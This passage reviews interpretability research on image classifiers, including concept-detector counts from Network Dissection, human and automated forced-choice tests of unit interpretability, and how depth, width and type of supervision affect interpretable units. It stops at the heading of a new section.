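The three repeats are the best available evidence on random variation between training runs. The published comparison of part detectors in AlexNet and VGG16 has no such repeats. Because the repeats gave similar counts, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap as large as the one between 40 and 84 objects. Smaller gaps are less certain, since the count changes slightly even within a single run. MIT CSAIL counted 64 concepts after 1.2 million training iterations, three more than in the other late result for the same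 network. All the repeats used AlexNet and one set of scenes, so they do not show how much counts vary for ResNet or GoogLeNet. The order of neighbours in the ranking, such as ResNet and DenseNet, could depend on the particular networks tested.

### One family at several depths

To isolate the effect of depth, researchers would train versions of one design that differ only in their number of layers, keeping the width of the tested layer, the images, the labels and the training settings the same. With equal widths, the number of concept detectors and the ratio of detectors to units would rank the networks in the same order.

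ResNet is well suited to separating depth from width because its standard versions with 50, 101 and 152 layers all end in a layer of 2,048 units. They have 16, 33 and 50 blocks in four stages. The last stage has three blocks in every version, and the deeper versions add blocks only in the middle stages. Any difference in the final units would therefore come from the added blocks before the last stage. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also allow this comparison, since both end in 512 units. Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-152 would mix depth with width.

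In the experiments by Bau and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, each family of classification networks appears at only one depth. Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, but on captions instead of category labels, so comparing its detectors with those of ResNet-152 would not isolate the effect of depth.

Each version would need several training runs, because averaging k runs per depth divides the random variation in a comparison by √k. For example, if counts varied between runs with a standard deviation of three concepts, the difference between two depths would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 with four runs at each. A difference of five concepts would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but a difference of two could easily do so.

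Deeper ResNets usually classify more accurately, so to separate the effect of depth from that of accuracy, researchers would also have to compare the three ResNet versions at equal accuracy, using concept counts recorded during training. If all three matched about the same number of concepts, ResNet-152's lead over AlexNet would have to come mainly from ways in which all ResNets differ from AlexNet, such as their wide last layer and their shortcuts.

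## Whether people understand the units of larger networks better

The number of unique detectors counted in a layer depends on the list of concepts used and on how many units the layer has. A test in which people predict what a unit responds to requires no such list and scores each unit separately. Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a test on nine networks in 2023 to find out whether people understand units better in larger networks or in networks trained on more images.

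### A choice between two photographs

In each trial, the participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that weakly activate it. The task is to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, belongs with the strong group. Guessing would give an interpretability score of 50 per cent. Participants don't have to name the pattern, so someone who sees nine striped objects can pick the zebra without deciding whether the unit responds to stripes, contrast or black and white.

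The researchers summarised a unit's response to a photograph by averaging its activation map, so the test ignores where in the picture the unit responds. For each unit they took the 200 ImageNet photographs with the highest averages, roughly the top one in every 6,000, and the 200 with the lowest. They used 180 from each group as examples and 20 as candidates for the choice. In a second version of the test, they replaced the example photographs with synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting the pixels step by step until the unit responds strongly.

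The researchers sampled 84 units from each network by choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, so narrow layers counted as much as wide ones. Thirty people judged each unit. The published dataset covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every check on attention and speed.

The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant. In their pilot study, the standard deviation of scores between units was 0.15. With 84 units per network, the difference between two averages then has a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/84), or about 2.3 points. Nine networks form 36 pairs, and a gap would need to be about seven points to be significant after correcting for that many comparisons. The experiment could easily miss a gain of three or four points from extra layers.

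### Similar scores for nine networks

With natural photographs, every network scored about 80 per cent, and most differences were not significant. GoogLeNet was the oldest and smallest of the nine networks, with 6.8 million parameters, and none of the others was easier to understand. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional design from 2022 with 89 million parameters, scored lower. Zimmermann and colleagues write on their project page that GoogLeNet is "still more interpretable" than the other eight, but the statistics do not support so strong a claim, since the same page reports no significant effect of any design choice.

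The sampling may also have slightly favoured GoogLeNet. Its units came only from the last layers of its blocks, as in earlier studies, while some units from the other convolutional networks came from normalisation layers, which rescale activations. A later automated study found that normalisation layers score slightly lower than convolutional ones.

Four of the networks differ in depth or width. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 come closest to a controlled comparison, because both have 50 layers but WideResNet-50 has more units in each block. GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 have 22, 50 and 201 layers, but they also connect their layers differently, so a drawback of some other feature could hide a benefit of depth. None of the other three networks improved on GoogLeNet. This is evidence against a large benefit from size in these designs, but it does not measure the effect of adding layers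 to a single design.

The other comparisons were between networks trained differently. ResNet-50 and a vision transformer were each trained in two versions, one on about a million ImageNet photographs and one on 400 million images with captions. The larger collection made no practically relevant difference to the average score. Another ResNet-50 was trained to be robust, meaning that tiny deliberate changes to the pixels are less likely to mislead it. With synthetic images, it scored significantly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50 and every other network in that version of the test except GoogLeNet. There was no comparable gain with natural photographs, so robust training probably improved the synthetic images more than it changed the units. Natural photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

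### Less extreme photographs

A score of 80 per cent reflects how well people predict a unit's response at the two ends of its range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its caption-trained version in three harder forms. The examples still came from the extremes, but the photographs people chose between were less extreme. The strong photograph came from the 99th percentile in the first form, and from the 95th and 85th in the other two. Even at the 99th percentile, about 12,000 ImageNet photographs activate the unit more.

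Scores fell sharply at the first step and kept falling after it. With synthetic examples, they dropped close to 50 per cent at the first step. The units people understood best at the extremes were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions, so the easy test is a poor guide even to which units are predictable in general.

A unit might respond to one thing at its peak and to another at the 95th percentile, in which case the examples would mislead people. The researchers checked the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth peak in each distribution, with no separate cluster at the top. That makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely, but a unit could still shift gradually from one kind of image to another without leaving a gap in its activations. A weaker activation may also come from a smaller or partly hidden example of the same thing, which is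 harder for people to spot. In both cases, someone who has seen only a unit's strongest images knows little about its ordinary behaviour.

### An average unit and a layer's coverage

GoogLeNet ranks fourth of five by unique detectors, but no network scored higher for interpretability in the forced-choice test. These results can both be correct because the detector count measures how many listed concepts a layer covers, while the interpretability score measures how predictable an average unit is.

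A layer can have a high average score with people but few unique detectors, or the reverse, as an invented example shows. In one layer, 100 units all respond to cars, and people choose correctly in 95 per cent of trials, so the layer scores very well but has only one unique detector. A second layer has 1,000 units. One hundred of them match 100 different concepts and also score 95 per cent, while the other 900 score 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. This layer has 100 unique detectors but an average score of only 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 55 = 59 per cent. Adding units to a layer without changing the existing ones can easily lower its average score but never its number of unique detectors.

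The earlier counts for scene-trained networks show a milder version of this. ResNet-152's units matched about twice as many kinds of object as AlexNet's, but the share of units that matched any object was only six percentage points higher. That share is more like an interpretability score than the number of kinds is.

The ranking by unique detectors uses only the last convolutional layer, whereas the forced-choice test samples units throughout the network. The forced-choice test also counts any recognisable pattern, including those missing from the list of concepts. GoogLeNet is the only network in both comparisons, since the ResNets and DenseNets in one have different numbers of layers from those in the other.

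### Replacing people with a program

A complete comparison using human participants would be too expensive, since testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues instead used a program that relies on DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers had tuned to human judgements.

Call the strongly and weakly activating examples E⁺ and E⁻, and the two new photographs q⁺ and q⁻. The program computes s(q, E), the average similarity between a new photograph and the examples in a group. Its probability of choosing correctly is:

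p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

The first square bracket is large when the strong photograph looks more like the strong examples than the weak ones, and the second is the same calculation for the weak photograph. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 when the brackets are equal. The constant α sets how far p moves from 0.5 for a given difference between the brackets, and the researchers fitted it to 5 per cent of the units that people had judged. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

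For single units, the correlation of 0.80 between the program and people is almost as high as it could be. Thirty answers per unit leave random error in the human scores, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. For whole networks, the correlation was 0.98 across 14 experimental conditions. There were more conditions than networks because the researchers had tested two of the nine networks in several settings. The conditions differ much more than the nine networks do in the easy test, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well the program can separate two networks whose human scores are a few points apart.

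In a second check, the researchers tested the program's predictions on units that people had not yet seen. They picked the 42 units the program scored highest and the 42 it scored lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested them with 236 participants. The program had predicted an average score of 0.99 for the best units, and for the worst, 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The participants' scores were close to these predictions.

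People can answer correctly in the human test by ruling out the weak photograph. The program also has this weakness, because a close match between q⁻ and E⁻ raises p. Agreement between the program and people therefore doesn't show that either has identified what activates the unit.

### Scores across 835 models

Nearly all of the 835 models the program scored come from a public library of image classifiers. Their average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet has the highest. This ranking covers all layers except the first and last, so favourable sampling cannot be the only reason GoogLeNet did well in the human test.

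The best units score near 0.95 in every model, and the models differ mainly in how many very poor units they have. In the models with the widest spread, the scores form two clusters, one of ordinary units and one only slightly above 0.5. The images that activate a unit in the lower cluster have almost nothing visible in common. A model can therefore have a low average because of a minority of unreadable units, even when its typical unit is as clear as in any other model.

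The four networks that bear on depth and width rank differently when the photographs are less extreme:

| Network | Layers | Place among the four, most extreme photographs | Place among the four, 2nd and 98th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| WideResNet-50 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| DenseNet-201 | 201 | 4 | 2 |

With the most extreme photographs, the networks rank in order of depth, the shallowest first. With less extreme photographs, DenseNet-201 moves from last place to second, and the wide ResNet overtakes the ordinary one. The test used only one trained copy of each network, so some of these rankings may be due to chance. In any case, a claim that depth lowers or raises the interpretability of units would depend on which part of a unit's range the test covers.

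### Accuracy and interpretability

The human test with natural photographs showed no relation between a network's interpretability and its accuracy. ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent across the nine networks, but their interpretability scores hardly varied. With synthetic images, the scores fell as accuracy rose.

With 835 models, a negative relation also appears for natural photographs. The correlation between accuracy and average score is −0.54, so accuracy accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation between models. Zimmermann and colleagues list the models that no other model beats on both measures, and these are five of them:

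| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| Vision transformer, base size, 8-pixel patches | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36, a mix of convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

Between GoogLeNet and this ResNet-50, accuracy rises by 12 points while the score falls by only 0.007. A network can therefore be much more accurate than GoogLeNet, and more than twice as deep, with almost equally interpretable units. The score falls by another 0.037 over the next seven points of accuracy, but the models also change from convolutional networks to transformers and mixed designs.

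That change is one reason not to read the correlation as an effect of accuracy. The most accurate models in the library also tend to be newer and larger, and many had extra training images. Any of these differences could lower the scores. Many of the 835 models are closely related, such as those that share a design but were trained with different recipes, so they provide fewer than 835 independent observations. The ResNet-50 provides better evidence, because its average score declined after the first pass through its training images while its accuracy kept rising. Its design and data stayed the same throughout, but the later measurements also came after more training.

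Whatever its cause, the negative correlation counts against the idea that deeper networks have more concept detectors because they are better at recognition. If accuracy made units in general easier to understand, the most accurate of these models should not have the lower averages. Accuracy could still increase the number of concepts that a layer covers.

### Room for more features

Zimmermann and colleagues had two reasons to expect larger models and datasets to help. The first is that models trained on more images make decisions more like those of people, perhaps because they rely on the same image features. However, the researchers found that networks that scored higher on a benchmark of human-like decisions were no more interpretable.

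The second reason is that features don't have to share units as much in a larger network. If a layer has to represent wheels, grass and faces but has only two units, at least one unit must help represent more than one of them. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and it makes units polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. With a third unit, each feature could have its own. A network with more units should therefore have fewer polysemantic ones, and people should find its units easier to predict.

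The argument assumes that the number of features stays the same while the number of units grows. A larger network may instead learn more features. If a layer grows from 256 to 512 units and the network uses it to represent 2,000 features instead of 1,000, the features are as crowded as before. Training also does not directly reward the network for separating features when it has room to do so. Even a unit that represents a single feature may be hard to understand if people don't recognise that feature.

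The argument also applies more directly to width than to depth. Extra layers give the network more units, but each original layer still has to represent as many features with the same number of units, unless the extra layers represent some of those features instead.

The nine networks scored similarly, so scale alone did not produce an improvement large enough to matter in practice. The scores cannot rule out harm from crowding, because nobody measured how many features each network had to represent. The most direct test of the argument is the comparison of ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50, in which extra width brought no clear gain.

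Within networks, the automated scores fit the argument somewhat better. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted convolutional and linear layers into five groups by width relative to the rest of the network, and found a correlation of 0.94 between width and average score. They took this as a hint that making layers wider, rather than adding more of them, could make a model more interpretable. But averaging within five groups removes most of the variation. Across individual layers the correlation is only 0.26, so width accounts for about 7 per cent of the variance in scores, and some of that may be due to depth, since later layers are often wider. Width was also measured relative to other layers in the same network, so the result doesn't show that a wider network would score higher than a narrow one.

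A sparse autoencoder relieves crowding more directly, by spreading a trained layer's activations over a larger set of artificial units. It learns to reconstruct the activations from these units, only a few of which are active at a time. For a ResNet-50 layer with an average score of 0.854, autoencoders with ten times as many units scored as high as 0.922. For a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, they brought no strong benefit. This suggests that some layers contain clear features that their own units mix together. If so, adding units can help when training explicitly favors having only a few active at a time, which ordinary training of a larger network does not do.

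### Newer tests

Later work has made the comparison between designs less certain. The published scores were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for a vision transformer. Colin and colleagues measured baselines for both networks using uninformative examples, and these were 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the transformer. Measured against these baselines, the ranking reverses, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own.

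The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline. ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points over its baseline and the transformer 46.4, and each achieved about 57 per cent of its possible gain. Neither correction establishes which network's units people understand better, but both show that a raw difference of three points means very little. The baselines of the other seven networks are unknown, so the same doubt applies to GoogLeNet's position in the human test.

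*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces automatic measures of how clear, similar and polysemantic a unit's example images appear, and checks them against human judgements. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower on interpretability, as did vision transformers. The 2024 study on convolutional networks also found that transformers tend to score low, but the two studies disagree about whether better convolutional networks have clearer units. They define interpretability differently and compare different sets of models, so whether the relation is positive or negative may depend on both choices.

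In 2026, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with tasks that gave participants no options to eliminate. Participants studied examples of a feature, then either clicked where it should appear in a new photograph or described it in words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders in the last layer of six vision transformers, so the results do not describe single units or convolutional networks. The clicks scored between 71 and 86 on a scale where 50 is chance.

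Two of the six models were trained on the same kind of labels and have the same number of layers, but one is twice as wide. The wider model scored 86, compared with 80.3 for the other. Participants also agreed more in their descriptions of its features, although the descriptions fitted the images equally well in both models. This is modest evidence that width helps, but the wider model's autoencoder also had twice as many features.

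Across all six models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the click score was −0.48, which is not significant. With only six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, so this result is consistent with either the negative relation reported in 2024 or no relation. The researchers nevertheless conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

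The best predictor of the click score was how tightly a feature's activation concentrates in one region of the image, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of this relation may come from the task, since a concentrated feature gives people something definite to click on, but it also appeared with descriptions in words. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relation among the units of single convolutional networks and found none, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. To find out whether concentrated activations make units in convolutional networks easier to understand, or only distinguish one transformer from another, researchers would need to run the newer tasks on both kinds of network.

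## Scene labels, captions, weak labels and no labels

An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes has the same layers and number of units as one trained to recognise objects, so comparing the two avoids the differences in depth and width that complicate comparisons between architectures. However, the photographs differ as well as the labels. ImageNet pictures usually centre on one object, while Places pictures show whole rooms, streets and landscapes.

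In 2014, Zhou and colleagues had people describe these networks' units and sort each description into one of six types, from simple elements and colours up to objects and scenes. Zhou's lecture slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list 151 object detectors among the scene-trained network's 256 units after the last pooling step (59 per cent), and 59 in the object-trained network (23 per cent).

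The 2014 paper gives no total for the object-trained network. In the scene-trained network, Zhou and colleagues count 115 units that do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do, fewer than in the slides. The slides and the paper may use different cut-offs. The slides include a pool-table detector although only 70 per cent of its images fit that description, whereas the paper's comparison of the two networks left out units below 75 per cent. In 2017, Zhou and colleagues asked raters to check the descriptions from the earlier study, and 114 object units remained. Even this strictest count is nearly twice the 59 in the object-trained network.

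Zhou and colleagues had reason to expect the difference because objects in a scene move about independently. A lamp, for example, can stand almost anywhere in a bedroom, so a network that recognises scenes benefits from detecting each object separately. An object whose parts have nearly fixed positions, such as a face, can be divided into pieces in many ways that work equally well for recognition, and most of those pieces would have no name.

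Using Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues also counted more unique detectors in networks trained on Places than in those trained on ImageNet. Places training gave AlexNet nearly twice as many unique object detectors as ImageNet training, but gave ResNet-152 only slightly more. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 had more units in total that matched some object, though.

The test's vocabulary may explain part of this pattern. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so a network trained on them may develop many dog units. All those that match "dog" count as one unique detector. A unit that responds to a single breed may not count at all, because it misses most of the pixels labelled "dog". Zhou and colleagues mention this bias, giving the example of a unit that detects only the legs of wooden stools and therefore overlaps poorly with "chair". Broden also takes its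 scenes and many of its objects from ADE, a dataset of annotated scenes, which probably favours networks trained on Places.

The number of training photographs does not easily explain the lead, because the AlexNet with the most unique detectors was trained on Places365, the smaller edition of Places. Bau and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Places365 together. It had fewer unique detectors than the AlexNet trained on Places365 alone, even though its training data included more photographs and both kinds of label. This may be because the combined network had to use the same 256 units in its last convolutional layer for both tasks.

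### Why objects and parts give opposite rankings

In the part-detection experiment by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, the scene-trained AlexNet had the lowest last-layer score of the six networks, which seems to contradict these results. Random variation between trained copies of the ImageNet network cannot explain the conflict, because Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used the same public release of it as Zhou and colleagues.

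Different units score well on the two tests. The part test covers only parts of objects such as cows, cars and bottles, so a unit that responds reliably to lamps, pool tables or the sea cannot raise the score. Network Dissection counts lamps and pool tables as objects, and its list contains 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts. Parts therefore make up about a fifth of the concepts that can add to the number of unique detectors.

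The human descriptions that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2014 confirm that scene labels gave AlexNet more object detectors and fewer part detectors than object labels did. The scene-trained network also had more scene units, while the object-trained one had more units for simple elements and colours. Zhou and colleagues obtained all these descriptions by a single method, so the networks' opposite rankings on the part test and Network Dissection cannot come only from differences between those two methods.

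An overall ranking would then depend on the weight given to each type of concept. ImageNet would probably come first on a list of only parts, and Places on a list of only household furniture. A single count of interpretable units is therefore a poor way to compare types of supervision when the training sets have different subjects.

### Retraining a network on the other labels

Zhou and colleagues also followed individual units as the training task changed. They finetuned the ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, and the Places365-trained one on ImageNet. Training on scenes was needed to recognise them well. In the 2014 study, a simple classifier using the ImageNet network's features reached only 40.8 per cent accuracy on scenes, compared with 50.0 per cent for the network trained on scenes from the start.

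Roughly half the units in the fifth layer kept their concept:

| Direction of finetuning | Units with the same concept | Units with a new concept | Number of different objects matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Places | 139 of 256 (54%) | 117 | Falls at first, then rises |
| Places to ImageNet | 135 of 256 (53%) | 121 | Falls slowly |

The last column is the best evidence that the training set itself affects the number of object detectors. Each network keeps its design and starts from weights trained on the other task, yet the number of detectors eventually rises with finetuning on Places and falls with finetuning on ImageNet. The finetuned networks also reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, and did so faster.

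One unit of the ImageNet network first detected white dogs. During finetuning on Places, its best match changed to white, then to a crystalline texture, and finally to waterfalls. Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. When a Places network was finetuned on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, as expected from ImageNet's many dog breeds.

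Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| Similarity between old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

If these judgements are right, 93 per cent of the changed units kept some visual property, so finetuning mostly reused existing patterns. But the categories are broad, and almost any two concepts share a shape, texture or colour to some degree. Classifying random pairs of concepts in the same way would show how often such similarities occur by chance.

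The figures of 139 and 135 are also hard to interpret without a comparison, because units can change concept even when the task stays the same. In an AlexNet trained only on scenes, one unit switched from detecting roads to detecting cars, and another from roads to aeroplanes. To find out how many of the 117 changes were due to the new labels, researchers would have to continue training the ImageNet network on ImageNet for the same number of steps and count the changes.

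Many of the labels must also be weak matches. The counts cover all 256 units, but in a scene-trained AlexNet only about 40 per cent of units pass the usual cut-off for any concept. For a unit below the cut-off, the best label may score only slightly higher than the next, so a small change in the unit could change its label.

### Locating objects without boxes

In the comparison by Bau and colleagues, the AlexNet with the most unique detectors was trained on scene labels, so it was only weakly supervised for objects.

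An image label is weak supervision for an object's location. A common way to get locations out of such labels is class activation mapping, which Zhou describes as an application of the idea that units act as concept detectors. It replaces the fully connected layers with global average pooling, so the score of a class is a weighted sum of each unit's average activation. If wₖ is the weight of unit k for the class "car" and Aₖ(x, y) is its activation at one position, the map for that class is:

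M(x, y) = Σ wₖ · Aₖ(x, y), with the sum running over all units k

The average of M over all positions equals the score for "car", apart from any constant term. High values therefore mark the parts of the photograph that raise the score, and can be used to place a box around the car. The change lowered classification accuracy by two to three per cent and removed 90 per cent of the network's parameters.

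A map can be good even if no single unit is interpretable, because the formula uses only the weighted sum of the units. Suppose one unit responds to wheels, with activation w, and another responds to grass, with activation g. If the "car" class has a weight of 1 on the first and 0 on the second, its map is w. Rotating the two units by 45 degrees gives activations of (w + g)/√2 and (w − g)/√2, which both mix wheels and grass. With a weight of 1/√2 on each, the map is still w.

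The same holds for a whole layer. The random rotation that removed most of AlexNet's unique detectors would leave every class activation map unchanged if the weights were adjusted to match. A network can therefore locate objects equally well with many or few interpretable units.

Zhou and colleagues used individual units of the scene-trained AlexNet to outline objects in photographs from SUN, a dataset in which almost every visible object is labeled. They judged that many of the units performed very well. This supports the claim that those units detect objects, because each outline came from one unit alone, not from a weighted sum of units.

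The closest unit-level test of a network built for class activation maps used a widened AlexNet that ended in global average pooling. The network's additional detectors could come from either the added width or the pooling.

Other weak labels, such as hashtags, are unreliable as well as incomplete. Neither Bau and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested a network trained on hashtags or a weakly supervised object detector, so their results cannot show how unreliable labels affect units. One could study the effect by replacing a growing share of ImageNet's labels with random ones and counting the concept detectors at each step. Networks can learn even completely random labels by memorising the photographs, so high training accuracy would not guarantee that concept detectors survive.

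### Captions

To test supervision by captions, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each. The ResNet passed its features to a second network, which wrote a caption one word at a time. The ResNet learned only from errors in these captions and never received a list of object categories, but its last convolutional layer still developed many object detectors.

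Zhou and colleagues conclude that captions carry information about high-level concepts. Their result supports this, but it does not show whether captions are better or worse than category labels, because they did not test a ResNet-18 trained on category labels. COCO photographs usually show several objects in their normal surroundings. As in Places, this content could encourage units to become object detectors whatever form the labels take.

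COCO would suit a fairer comparison, because its photographs have object boxes and outlines as well as captions. Researchers could train one ResNet-18 on the boxes, one on a list of the objects in each photograph, one on the captions and one without labels. The photographs and architecture would be the same, so differences between the units would have to come from the labels or from the training method each kind of label requires.

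CLIP's training on captions and many more images did not make ResNet-50's units easier to recognise in the forced-choice test, although one change could have helped and the other hurt, cancelling each other out. The forced-choice score also doesn't measure how many different concepts the units cover, and the rich vocabulary of captions might help most with that.

### Twelve tasks without labels

In 2017, Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to ten self-supervised networks, and Zhou and colleagues later extended the set to twelve. Five of the twelve learned from still images, for example by reordering shuffled tiles, filling in a missing region or adding colour to a grey photograph. Six learned from movement, for example by tracking a patch through a video or sorting frames into the right order. One learned to predict the sound that goes with a video frame. Eleven used AlexNet or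 a design derived from it, and one used VGG.

These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The networks trained on colouring and tracking relied especially on textures, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising a texture may be enough for those tasks. But some units of the sound network detected objects and parts, and the networks trained on tiles and on colouring had detectors for people's heads.

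Although its task was to predict colours, the colouring network had almost no colour detectors because it received only grey photographs. Its units could at most respond to things that tend to have a certain colour, such as grass.

Zhou and colleagues infer that self-supervision is much weaker at producing interpretable concepts than training on a large labelled dataset. The difference is clear in these networks, but the missing labels need not be the cause, because several of the networks were also trained on different images, taken from video rather than from ImageNet or Places.

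The self-supervised networks had also learned features that were less useful for recognition. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last convolutional layer of each network and measured its accuracy on other datasets. The supervised networks did much better, and accuracy rose with the number of different objects that the units matched. However, the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so the gap between the clusters alone can produce this correlation, even if accuracy and object detectors are unrelated within each cluster.

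The self-supervised networks could therefore have had few object detectors because their training methods did not yet work well. If so, a self-supervised network that recognises objects about as well as a supervised one should have about as many object detectors.

### From no labels to all labels

Contrastive learning made such a test possible. It alters a photograph in two ways, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give both versions features that are similar to each other but different from those of other photographs. By 2020, several self-supervised methods of this general kind came close to supervised training on ImageNet, and some gave better results after finetuning for object detection.

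Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *UniMoCo*, extended a contrastive method called MoCo so that it could also use labels. In MoCo, a photograph has only one positive, the other altered version of itself, and all other photographs in the comparison are negatives. In UniMoCo, photographs with the same label become positives too. Let s₊ be the similarity between the features of the photograph and those of a positive, and s₋ the similarity to a negative. The network learns by minimising:

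L = log(1 + Σ exp(s₋ − s₊)), with the sum running over every pair of one positive and one negative

The value is low when every positive is more similar to the photograph than any negative is. Without labels, the formula reduces to MoCo's. Each photograph is compared with 65,536 stored photographs, so when all 1,000 ImageNet categories are labelled, about 66 of the stored photographs are positives from its own category.

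Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with none, 10, 30, 60 or 100 per cent of the labels. They compared these versions with a ResNet-50 trained by cross-entropy, the standard method, which rewards the network for giving a high probability to the correct category:

| Training | Share of labels | ImageNet accuracy | Detection AP on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
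| Contrastive | 0% | 71.1% | 57.4 |
| Contrastive | 10% | 72.0% | 57.4 |
| Contrastive | 30% | 75.1% | 57.7 |
| Contrastive | 60% | 76.2% | 57.8 |
| Contrastive | 100% | 76.4% | 57.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 76.5% | 53.5 |

Accuracy here is that of a simple classifier trained on the finished features. The detection scores come from finetuning each network with boxes.

They then applied Network Dissection to the last stage of each network. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend, and the version trained with 10 per cent of the labels had the most. But the total number of units that matched a concept rose consistently with the share of labels. Even the contrastive network trained without labels had more matching units than the network trained by cross-entropy with all the labels. Dai and colleagues conclude that labels are not critical to interpretability. They give the counts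 only in bar charts.

This is a much better test of supervision than comparing ImageNet with Places, because the photographs and the design stay the same. It suggests that adding labels makes more units match a concept, but mostly concepts that other units already cover. That would make sense if labels lead the network to use more units for the things that separate its categories.

Dai and colleagues offer another explanation for the missing trend. A unit may match several concepts, but Network Dissection counts only the best match, so some concepts go unrecorded. This could hide a real increase, but only if networks trained with more labels lose more concepts this way. It is also possible that the 2,048 units in the last stage of ResNet-50 already cover most of the concepts the network can separate, leaving little room for an increase. Repeating the experiment with a narrower layer would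 show whether more labels increase coverage when there are fewer units.

The comparison with cross-entropy is less controlled. Cross-entropy and contrastive learning have different training objectives, and Dai and colleagues note that contrastive training with labels needs more iterations to reach the same accuracy. They trained the contrastive networks for 800 epochs. The higher total without labels may come from longer training or from the method. Either way, the early self-supervised networks were poor evidence of what training without labels can produce.

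*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) finds a similar pattern in vision transformers, which are not convolutional. The paper compares DINOv2, a self-supervised model, with a supervised model of the same architecture. DINOv2 learns by self-distillation, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself for different views of the same picture. The test measures how well each dimension of a model's features, taken alone, separates a broad group of ImageNet categories, such as birds or furniture, from the rest. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

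In DINOv2, at least one dimension scored above 0.70 for 9 of the 12 groups, compared with 11 in the supervised model. Summed over the groups, the number of dimensions above 0.70 was 90 in DINOv2 and 310 in the supervised model. Here, too, labels affected the number of units per concept more than the number of concepts covered.

The two models' best single dimensions often scored nearly the same. DINOv2 scored slightly higher for primates, furniture and food, while the supervised model had its largest lead for dogs, at 0.758 compared with 0.666. The test favours the supervised model because the groups consist of categories it learned to tell apart, but DINOv2 learned from many more photographs. Each score is also the highest among hundreds of dimensions, some of which would exceed 0.5 by chance. When the test combined 50 dimensions to separate animals from everything else, the supervised model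 had a much clearer lead, at 0.977 compared with 0.831.

### More supervision and more interpretable units

If more informative labels always produced more interpretable units, each comparison should favour the network with the more informative labels. The results are mixed, and most comparisons changed something else as well:

| Comparison | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels and scene labels, AlexNet | More part detectors with object labels, more object detectors with scene labels | Photographs, number of images and categories |
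| Both kinds of label and scene labels alone, AlexNet | More unique detectors with scene labels alone | Photographs, number of images and categories |
| Category labels and early self-supervised tasks, mostly AlexNet | More object detectors with category labels | Training task, and in several cases the photographs |
| All labels and no labels, contrastive ResNet-50 | More matching units with labels, no clear trend in unique detectors | Nothing by design |
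| All labels with cross-entropy and no labels with contrastive learning, ResNet-50 | More matching units without labels | Training method |
| Category labels and self-distillation, vision transformer | Slightly more groups covered and many more matching dimensions with labels | Training method and photographs |

Only the contrastive ResNet-50 comparison isolates the effect of the labels. It supports the ordering for the number of matching units but not for the number of concepts they cover. It has just one network for each share of labels, so the peak in unique detectors at 10 per cent could be random variation. The steady rise in matching units is harder to attribute to chance, because if the labels had no effect, five networks would fall into that order only once in 120 times.

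The ResNet-50 result also makes it less clear why networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. If labels hardly change the number of concepts once the photographs are fixed, the difference may come from what the Places photographs show rather than from their scene labels. Training a contrastive network on Places without labels would test this. If it also matched more concepts than its ImageNet counterpart, the photographs alone would be enough to produce the difference.

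## Whether units represent what the training task needs

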